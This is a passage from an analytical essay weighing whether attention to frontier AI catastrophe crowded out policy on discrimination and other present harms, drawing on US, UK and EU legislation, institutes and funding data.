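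The change of government therefore explains the losses of 2025 much better than safety staff do. It is less relevant to 2023 and 2024, when a friendlier president might have done more about present harms if his advisers had spent less time on frontier models. The critics could also argue that a federal law would have been harder to undo than an executive order, and that Congress did not pass one when it had the chance.

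### The federal agenda in late 2026

By December 2026, federal policy focused more on frontier models than anything Biden signed. The White House Accord of September 29 is a set of voluntary commitments between Trump and AI companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These deadlines concern how developers manage their own systems and don't directly help tenants or job applicants. Because the commitments are voluntary, they also do little to constrain developers legally.

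Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | Main approach to frontier models | What it could offer on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
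| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on the pace of progress | Leaves stronger state laws in place, and makes developers liable for some harm to third parties |

The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what ethics critics ask for, because it could give an injured person a legal claim. But it covers a model's unintended actions, and in a typical wrongful denial the software does what an employer or agency bought it to do. The MONITOR Act revives the idea behind the 2023 licensing plans in a more favorable political climate.

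A critic could reasonably say this list shows that the prediction came true, since Congress's leading AI proposals are about catastrophe and protection from discrimination depends on which state laws survive. The safety side would answer that these bills followed the Hugging Face breach and a public warning from inside Anthropic, and that leaving state laws alone is a real concession when the president wants to override them. The timing favors that explanation of why the bills appeared, but it doesn't settle whether lawmakers, once they had decided to write an AI law, might have done more in it for people harmed by ordinary software.

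### State laws on frontier models and on discrimination

State legislators paid considerable attention to present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 percent of the committee reports and 70 percent of the research papers, and misinformation came up in 44 and 46 percent. The committees put significantly less emphasis than the researchers on severe but unlikely dangers. This suggests that concern about catastrophe did not dominate the states' early discussion, though the comparison does not cover the laws that followed.

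California's frontier AI law, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order. The largest developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and not punish whistleblowers. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition does not cover harms such as a hiring program unfairly rejecting an applicant. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the AI Law Tracker.

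By contrast, Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' effects and manage the risks. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement.

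Legislators then introduced a replacement on May 1, and it was signed on May 14 after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It covers software that materially influences decisions on jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. From January 1, 2027, companies and agencies that use such software must tell people about it. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played, and the person affected can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

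Colorado's old law required steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one concentrates on notice (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). This is a serious loss for the ethics critics, because someone can now learn that software helped reject them without learning that it rejects people like them more often. But the change doesn't fit the redefinition version of the charge, in which technical testing replaces rights to notice and appeal. Colorado dropped the duties to assess systems and kept the individual's right to an explanation and a human review.

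There is also no sign that safety staff placed in government weakened Colorado's AI law. The opposition came from xAI, business groups and the Trump administration. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a December 2025 order, opens by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance", then singles out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the ban by July 2026, but federal officials cited it again in a proposal against state AI laws.

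The number of companies that each kind of law covers probably explains much of the contrast. California's frontier law puts its main duties on a handful of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A law on automated decisions covers employers, banks, insurers, hospitals and landlords, all of which have lobbyists, so it would face heavier opposition even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. Newsom's veto of a bill restricting employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers is consistent with this. He issued it two weeks after signing the frontier law, and objected that the bill was too broad a burden on business.

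Critics can argue instead that having just signed a celebrated AI safety law gave Newsom some political cover to refuse the unions. If so, the frontier law did hurt legislation on present harms. There is no direct evidence that Newsom reasoned this way, and he cited privacy rules already on the way as a better route. Those California rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's act, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

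Other states have passed laws on present harms in the same period. According to the AI Law Tracker, an Illinois law on AI in employment, part of the state's Human Rights Act, has been in effect since January 2026. Mills reports that since October, Connecticut has required employers that give formal notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. These laws count against any claim that the focus on frontier safety has kept states from acting on discrimination and labor.

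Colorado's remaining protections now depend heavily on enforcement by the attorney general. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking the company to court. The attorney general's office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, still asked for at least a year's delay after the final rules, or a binding limit on enforcement. A Coloradan who loses a job because of a faulty score in January 2027 will have a right to human review, but if the employer refuses, the outcome may depend largely on whether a state lawyer has time for the case.

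## Evidence from Britain and the European Union

In its white paper of March 2023, the British government dealt mostly with ordinary uses of AI. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The white paper gave fairness and redress the same standing as safety, though critics could fairly call it weak because it proposed no new law or regulator. By early November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was hosting 28 countries at Bletchley Park to discuss bioweapons and the loss of human control over AI.

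The government paid the salaries of most of the people who worked on that change, so Britain is a test of whether safety-minded experts can shift an agenda without philanthropic funding for their posts.

### How the Taskforce turned to the frontier

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* describes its purpose as safety research and advice on the risks and opportunities of AI, while UKAuthority described its initial focus as public services. On September 7 the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with a mission to evaluate risks from the most capable models.

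Sunak heard from company executives in the months between. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting listed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Matt Clifford, an investor on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies, helped design the Taskforce that spring, TIME reported.

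Sunak also had political reasons to choose this subject. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* credited him with attempting global leadership in a key area for Britain. The EU had been working on a law against discriminatory and intrusive AI since 2021, so Sunak had more room to lead on frontier models, where no government had yet established itself.

### Who advised the Taskforce, and who paid them

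In June, Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the Taskforce. Two months earlier, Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI".

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were both prominent on the safety side. The other two advisers were Clifford, the vice chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who led a body representing the medical profession. None of the seven biographies mentioned work on discrimination, labor or privacy.

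The research staff included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three organizations on the safety side, among them the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement that May. The Taskforce also announced work with RAND's Jeff Alstott, who had circulated his licensing plan in Congress in April. Its partners held differing views, though. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, lent two cofounders to design social evaluations of models. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the cybersecurity partnership, later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the safety side.

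Public money paid for the Taskforce. The department's top official was accountable for its spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and the department's conflict-of-interest rules covered appointments. Ministers chose the appointees, could end their employment and had to account for them to Parliament. Much of the objection to Horizon's privately funded fellows therefore does not apply to them.

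The recruits' public salaries do not show where their outlook came from. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped the Taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruism bodies, and that Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Grants of that size to an academic usually pay for a research group, and people do not change their opinions when they start drawing a civil service salary. If philanthropy had spent years building the pool of frontier AI researchers, a government that hired from it would get many people who shared the funder's priorities.

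The investigation behind the article, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), gave at least as much weight to ties with technology companies. For example, Hassabis and his DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company. Neither text identifies a decision that any of these ties changed. But Byline Times asked the department how its conflict rules worked in practice and got no reply, which is a reasonable grievance when the government relies on those rules.

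Politico made a stronger claim in September 2023, reporting that "doomers" linked to Silicon Valley and effective altruism were shaping Sunak's AI plans. Some of the best evidence for this claim comes from Hogarth. He wrote that when he arrived in June, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" Britain was making on frontier AI safety.

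Hogarth was praising a colleague in what was partly a recruitment notice, so he may have exaggerated. Still, nobody in a position to know has said anything as direct about a Horizon fellow, and one specialist among 1,500 officials could well have that much influence. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited Rajkumar, so if he shifted the agenda, he did so at a minister's invitation.

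### The Bletchley summit and the open letter

On October 30, 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the main British and American trade union federations among the signatories. They called the summit a closed event that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks and had marginalized the workers and communities AI affects most. Their examples of present harms included algorithms firing people and unfairly profiling loan applicants.

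The letter blames the companies that build frontier systems and "now seek to shape the rules". It doesn't mention effective altruism or funded staff. Its signatories objected to who was included in the discussions and which issues came first, but they did not see present and future harms as inherently competing concerns. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

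The UK government had already explained the summit's narrow focus in *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The event would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, but this was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias or mass automation. The government thought those were "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's own policies, which for Britain meant the work announced in the white paper.

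The international half of that answer had some substance. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how British negotiators were helping to draft the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, the first international treaty on AI. Britain signed it in September 2024. The domestic half was weaker. The government was referring people with complaints about biased software to regulators, but those regulators had received no new powers, and the white paper's principles had no legal force of their own.

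On the first day, delegates met in eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the chairs' conclusions:

| Roundtable | Chair | A main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Current models make some attacks slightly easier |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after release |
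| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but future ones might |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | AI threatens democracy, civil rights and fairness |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | Company policies do not replace regulation |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Deal with existing risks as well as emerging ones |
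| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Build a shared understanding and coordinate testing |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser | Study the existing risks of current models |

One of the four sessions on risk covered present harms, and the UK government's program listed bias among that session's subjects. That share was larger than the open letter implied but much smaller than its signatories wanted.

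A week later, Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that government researchers had opened one roundtable by demonstrating bias in a model (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The model produced less ambitious advice when they gave it cues that the person asking was working class. Clifford said he considered bias a safety risk. He also said that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that countries disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues at all.

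Emran Mian, a senior official at the same hearing, said that critics and reporters had "massively oversold" the split between groups concerned with present risks and those concerned with existential ones. Both men were defending an event they had organized. Mian also did not address the unions' complaint that almost nobody at Bletchley represented the people judged by hiring and firing software.

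The summit itself probably drew little attention away from present harms. Sunak probably would not have invited heads of government to discuss algorithmic discrimination if there had been no alarm about frontier models. Any larger loss came afterward, because the summit led to a permanent institute with guaranteed funding, while work on present harms got nothing comparable.

### The ethics board that closed

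In September 2023 the government let its independent board on data ethics lapse. The board had advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on fairness and public trust in the use of data. The board last met on September 5 and closed on September 9, according to the Centre's minutes (2023). The Taskforce announced its own advisers on September 7.

The Record reported that the government had closed the board without a public announcement, and contrasted the board's practical subjects with Sunak's interest in existential risk. The board's members included Rumman Chowdhury, known for auditing algorithms for bias, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, so even this board was not made up only of ethics critics.

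Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, told Parliament in his answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), that the members' fixed terms had ended that month and that the unit would continue, drawing on a broader range of expertise from across the department. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* described the replacement as a pool of external experts. The unit did continue, and was renamed in February 2024.

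This is the closest Britain came to visibly replacing one set of advisers with another, but the dates suggest a stronger link than the evidence establishes. The boards served different bodies, and nobody has produced a document connecting the two decisions. Still, ministers could have renewed the ethics board's terms and chose not to. At the same time, they were telling critics that existing processes would address bias, and the independent ethics board was one of those processes.

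### The safety institute's changing remit

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the summit's last day as the Taskforce's permanent successor. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. Ministers made the same promise to the UK Parliament.

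The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four priorities for early testing: capabilities that could help malicious users, societal impacts, the security of the systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". In February 2024, Hogarth announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts.

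Bias was less prominent in what the institute published. Its first technical results came from tests in April 2024 on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behavior, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. The institute kept studying societal impacts, such as persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots, but discrimination did not become one of its main tests.

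On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Its work would instead focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

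Kyle denied that this was a change of direction. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Hogarth, still the chair, also told UKAuthority that the focus had been on security from the start.

That account misstates the institute's remit, though it is mostly right about what the institute did in practice. The founding document clearly made discrimination part of the institute's work, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on such topics. But its most prominent tests had been about security. Critics can therefore show that the government dropped a promise, but they have less evidence that it stopped a large program of work.

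In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches how AI and data affect society, said he was "deeply concerned" to see attention to bias "explicitly cut out" of the AI Security Institute's scope. He told Fortune that the government seemed to be signaling that discrimination was no longer a priority. Before the Bletchley summit, he had told Tech Monitor that practical measures such as testing models before release could protect people from both present and hypothetical harms. The class-bias demonstration at the summit was a small example of this, and the institute's renaming made another such demonstration less likely.

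The influence of placed or recruited safety staff is a poor explanation for the decision. Kyle announced it at a security conference in Munich, days after Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a Paris summit. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked the renaming to that refusal and to Labour's hopes for economic growth. Under Trump, the American institute lost its fairness work within weeks of the British institute losing its own.

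Some AI safety advocates explained the renaming similarly. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* attributed it to governments' growing tendency to see technology as national power, and to the partisan fights associated with the word "safety". The AI Now Institute objected to the closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence, arguing that frontier models bring security weaknesses of their own. National security is the main factor in both explanations, as it was in the counts of American documents.

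As with the American institute, the outcome still fits the redefinition version of the charge. But discrimination was dropped from the British institute's agenda even though researchers can test a model for that too, as the institute's staff had shown. Loss of control stayed on the agenda, which Kyle justified by citing a report led by Bengio. Politics therefore explains the selection better than technical convenience does.

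### What the other programs received

Kyle named two alternatives that would deal with bias: the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems perform as their makers claim). Tech Monitor reported that the challenge asked entrants to tackle bias in a supplied model or discrimination in their own systems. When the government launched the challenge in October 2023, it offered up to £400,000 in total, compared with the Taskforce's first £100 million, which was 250 times as much.

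That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the challenge was only one small competition. Public research funders committed £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a university-led program, in 2023, and in February 2024 the government promised regulators £10 million to build their AI expertise. Together with the challenge, that comes to £41.4 million, or about two-fifths of what the Taskforce received. Regulators such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission also spend money on tackling discrimination that doesn't appear in any AI budget.

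But the institute's money was more secure. Mian told the Commons committee that the £100 million covered two financial years and that the government would maintain that level until the end of the decade. The challenge had no such promise. A competition can fund a few useful tools, but not a permanent staff to test each new model for bias, as the institute does for bioweapons. Fortune asked the government who would monitor bias now that the institute would not, and had received no answer by the time it published.

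None of this spending gives a wronged person a remedy. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the law on AI harms as "patchy and confused". Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. The committee called for new legislation, and its chair, Alex Sobel (2026), called for a single AI regulator. The report described the government's approach as focused on growth, with some important steps on national security. It did not list fear of extinction among the reasons the law had fallen behind.

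### Burnham's proposals

Prime Minister Andy Burnham put loss of control back at the top of Britain's agenda on November 30, 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a proposed "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact has four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

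Safety staff had a documented part in this. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him about companies using AI to build their next models. A prime minister quoting his own experts while announcing a policy is stronger evidence of influence than anything reporters found in Washington. He was also prompted by conversations that weekend with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and by a report on the same dangers that a Commons committee had just published.

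That report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's controls on AI, one of which is liability and redress, over about 14 pages. Its chapter on digital rights is two pages long. The committee was examining safety and security, so the imbalance was to be expected, but this was the report whose principles the prime minister took up.

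Burnham's announcement puts £500 million toward frontier testing, cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, without a separate figure for each. It also describes a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, as probably AI-enabled, and Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation into that attack. The announcement does not mention discrimination, although The Guardian reported in 2024 that an internal assessment had found bias in one of the systems the same department uses to look for benefit fraud.

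A defender could answer that incident reports and independent checks would help with both kinds of harm, and that a cyberattack on the benefits system is itself a present harm to claimants. The guardrails are broad enough to allow that, but they do not require it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union began with the ethics critics' concerns. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 dealt mainly with uses of AI such as hiring, credit and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models without replacing the earlier ones.

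In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice explaining how companies can comply with the added rules. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models broadly. The third and longest, on safety and security, applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses such a risk.

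The safety chapter treats risks in two ways. Companies must always assess four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

A company must also look for other systemic risks in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Discrimination comes under fundamental rights. If the company decides that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, it must evaluate and reduce that risk as it would the others. Otherwise, it has few further duties on discrimination under this chapter.

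Suppose a model advises women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience. Its developer must consider the problem, but may conclude that it is not systemic and take no further action. By contrast, the developer must test whether the model can help build a nerve agent, however unlikely the developer thinks that is.

Earlier drafts were stricter on this point. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology's European office protested that protecting fundamental rights was becoming optional, and Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought protections for reliable information were missing. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act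 wrote to the Commission that the draft narrowed the law they had agreed on.

The Commission's AI Office had appointed 13 independent experts as drafters, and they worked with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Some of the experts had already been involved in Britain's work on AI. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Rajkumar as one of his vice chairs. Schaake, who had run the Bletchley session on societal harms, chaired the group on governance. One of her vice chairs was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded.

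People from the safety side worked on the text, but a different group was responsible for identifying risks. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired that group. One of his vice chairs, Marta Ziosi, had studied racial bias in a predictive policing tool, so she probably already recognized discrimination as a real problem.

The drafters also had a legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the drafters repeated that condition in an appendix as a test for companies to apply. Discrimination arguably fails that test, because a crude program that ranks job applicants can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, but helping a novice make a pathogen takes a very capable system.

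The Act's text supports the critics equally well. The same definition includes harm to fundamental rights, and the preamble says systemic risk can include harmful bias and discrimination. If thousands of employers built the same model into their hiring tools, its bias could spread across a whole labor market, which is a reasonable meaning of "systemic". The law permitted either reading, and the drafters chose the one that required less of companies on discrimination.

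Companies had pressed for lighter duties throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had met with the drafters in workshops while other participants had much less access. The Trump administration also objected to the code. Some firms still found the final code too demanding, and Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that at least one company found duties on catastrophic risk easier to accept than duties on copyright and transparency.

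### The delay to the high-risk rules

The strongest reply to the code's critics is that the AI Act addresses discrimination in its rules on high-risk uses, which cover software for decisions on jobs, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Developers must manage risks to fundamental rights and examine their training data for bias. Many public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before they use such a system, and people seriously affected by its decisions can ask for an explanation. These rules apply to hiring software whether or not it uses a frontier model.

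The Act's first provisions to take effect also addressed present harms. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. The early date of these bans is evidence that the Act did not abandon present harms to focus on extinction.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Under a deal that negotiators for the Parliament and member governments reached in May 2026, the rules for uses such as hiring and benefits start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

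The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, as planned. They were originally due to start 12 months before the main high-risk rules, but the delay to those rules extends the gap to 28 months. The law is designed to address discrimination under other rules, but pointing this out is of little use to someone whom a program has rejected during the gap.

The Commission said the high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready and because European leaders wanted lighter regulation to help their firms compete. As in the American states, the high-risk rules also cover far more businesses than the frontier rules do. There is no sign that anyone postponed them to make room for work on rogue AI. In February 2025, for similar reasons, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people to sue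 over harm from AI. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records both the withdrawal and the delay to the draft code.

### The closest fit to displacement

Of these episodes, the code of practice comes closest to what the displacement argument predicts. Over successive drafts, a named present harm came off the compulsory list while the catastrophic risks stayed on it, and the drafters included AI safety experts. No American bill has produced a comparable set of drafts.

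There is no testimony about who asked for the change. Companies wanted fewer duties, and the legal definition gave the drafters a respectable reason to agree. Both could be true even if no safety-side expert cared about removing the discrimination duty. An expert who wanted strict rules on bioweapons might have given way on discrimination to keep companies on board, which would be displacement through bargaining. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that companies would have fought the discrimination duty whoever the drafters were.

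The British evidence that experts influenced the government is stronger than the evidence that work on present harms suffered as a result. Hogarth's praise for Rajkumar, and Burnham's use of the institute's letter, show that experts changed what ministers worked on. The clearest setback for work on present harms came later, when a different government, pursuing growth and national security, removed bias from the institute's remit. For the earlier period, the critics' best evidence is the guaranteed funding. In the autumn of 2023 the government had one new AI institution to create and fund until 2030, and it chose to focus that institution on frontier models. Britain still has no permanent public body whose main job is testing AI systems for discrimination.

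## Evidence from counts of attention, money and research

Researchers have counted things such as web searches, grants, conference papers and news stories, but nobody has published a record of how officials in Washington, London or Brussels divided their working hours between catastrophic risk and present harms. If alarm about extinction drew attention away from discrimination and surveillance, some of the counts for those topics should have fallen after spring 2023, or at least grown more slowly than they would have otherwise.

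### Web searches and followers

In December 2023, Grunewald made an early attempt to check whether attention to existential risk had drawn attention or resources away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cited his study in their rebuttal. Grunewald leans toward the safety side, and wrote that he was speaking for himself and not for his employer. He looked at five kinds of evidence, and thought that each was weak alone but that together they gave some reason to believe this had not yet happened. One was government policy, chiefly Executive Order 14110, and the other four came mostly from outside government.

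The most elaborate of these used Google searches since January 2022 for 14 topics: four subjects, five advocates and five organizations. ChatGPT could have raised searches for all of them at once, so Grunewald needed to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI. In its simplest form, his model is:

interest in a topic = β × interest in existential risk + γ × interest in AI generally + other causes

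The coefficient β estimates how far searches for a topic move when searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series typically varies) and general interest in AI stays the same. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is modest. It would move searches for a topic from the middle of their usual range to about the 62nd percentile.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
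|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of language models | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | -0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | -0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | -0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| AI ethics | -0.1 | -0.24 to -0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | -0.3 | -0.44 to -0.10 | +1.3 |

For ten of the 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, the interval contains zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. Grunewald named copyright as the one possible exception among present harms, and noted that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero. Searches for the phrase rose strongly overall, but if the model is right, they would have risen more without the interest in extinction. This is the pattern the critics describe,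 though the estimated effect is tiny.

The model is probably wrong, as Grunewald himself said. It assumes that the "other causes" of searches for a topic are unrelated to the other causes of interest in existential risk, but one news event can easily affect both. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, reporters wanted responses from critics, and readers may then have looked up Bender. The model would count those searches as a benefit to the ethics critics even if readers learned only that Bender disagreed with the letter. Grunewald also used the model to check whether interest in existential risk raised interest in prominent people on the safety side. The estimated effect was positive for four of them but slightly negative for Paul Christiano.

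Grunewald's second measure was the number of Twitter (now X) followers of well-known ethics critics. These critics gained followers at least as fast during and after the alarm of spring 2023 as before it. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time. This is good evidence that the dispute did not silence them. It is weaker evidence about attention to the harms they study, because a person can follow Whittaker for the argument about extinction without reading about worker monitoring.

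Grunewald also considered a comparison that people on the safety side like to make. They say environmentalists rarely complain that fear of climate catastrophe distracts from habitat loss or overfishing, and they ask why AI should be different. Grunewald was not convinced, because he thought the complaint was rare only where few people care solely about present damage, as in environmentalism, whereas a large group in AI does. Air pollution contributes to about 10 percent of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that climate change has taken attention from it. An expert he cited disagreed, saying that rich countries turned to the climate after getting air pollution under control and that poor countries never forgot about it. Grunewald pointed out that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

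Another weakness of the comparison is that one policy can serve both environmental causes, since burning less coal reduces both soot and carbon dioxide, whereas testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does nothing for an applicant whom hiring software has rejected.

### Money for groups working on present harms

Grunewald's figures on grants hold up better. He listed awards by the Ford and MacArthur Foundations, two major funders of the ethics critics. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year), and in August 2023, months after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations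 announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable.

Grunewald warned that a change in mood might not yet have reached foundations, which can take months to decide on a grant. Three years later, there is still no sign of a collapse in funding. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation lists Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network among the other members. If the foundations spread the money evenly over the program's five years, they will pay out $100 million a year, slightly more than the $97 million total of Open Philanthropy's two largest grants to the think tank CSET.

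Much of that money will go to causes only loosely related to this dispute, since the coalition also covers the arts and education. The money has also been slow to arrive. The partners planned to coordinate their own grants first and pool money in 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. In May 2026 they awarded the first $8 million from the pool and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Causeartist (2026), a site that covers social enterprise, lists DAIR and the AI Now Institute among nine groups that received $500,000 each. MacArthur had already made $10 million in related grants, including $2 million to AI Now, according to Almeida (2026).

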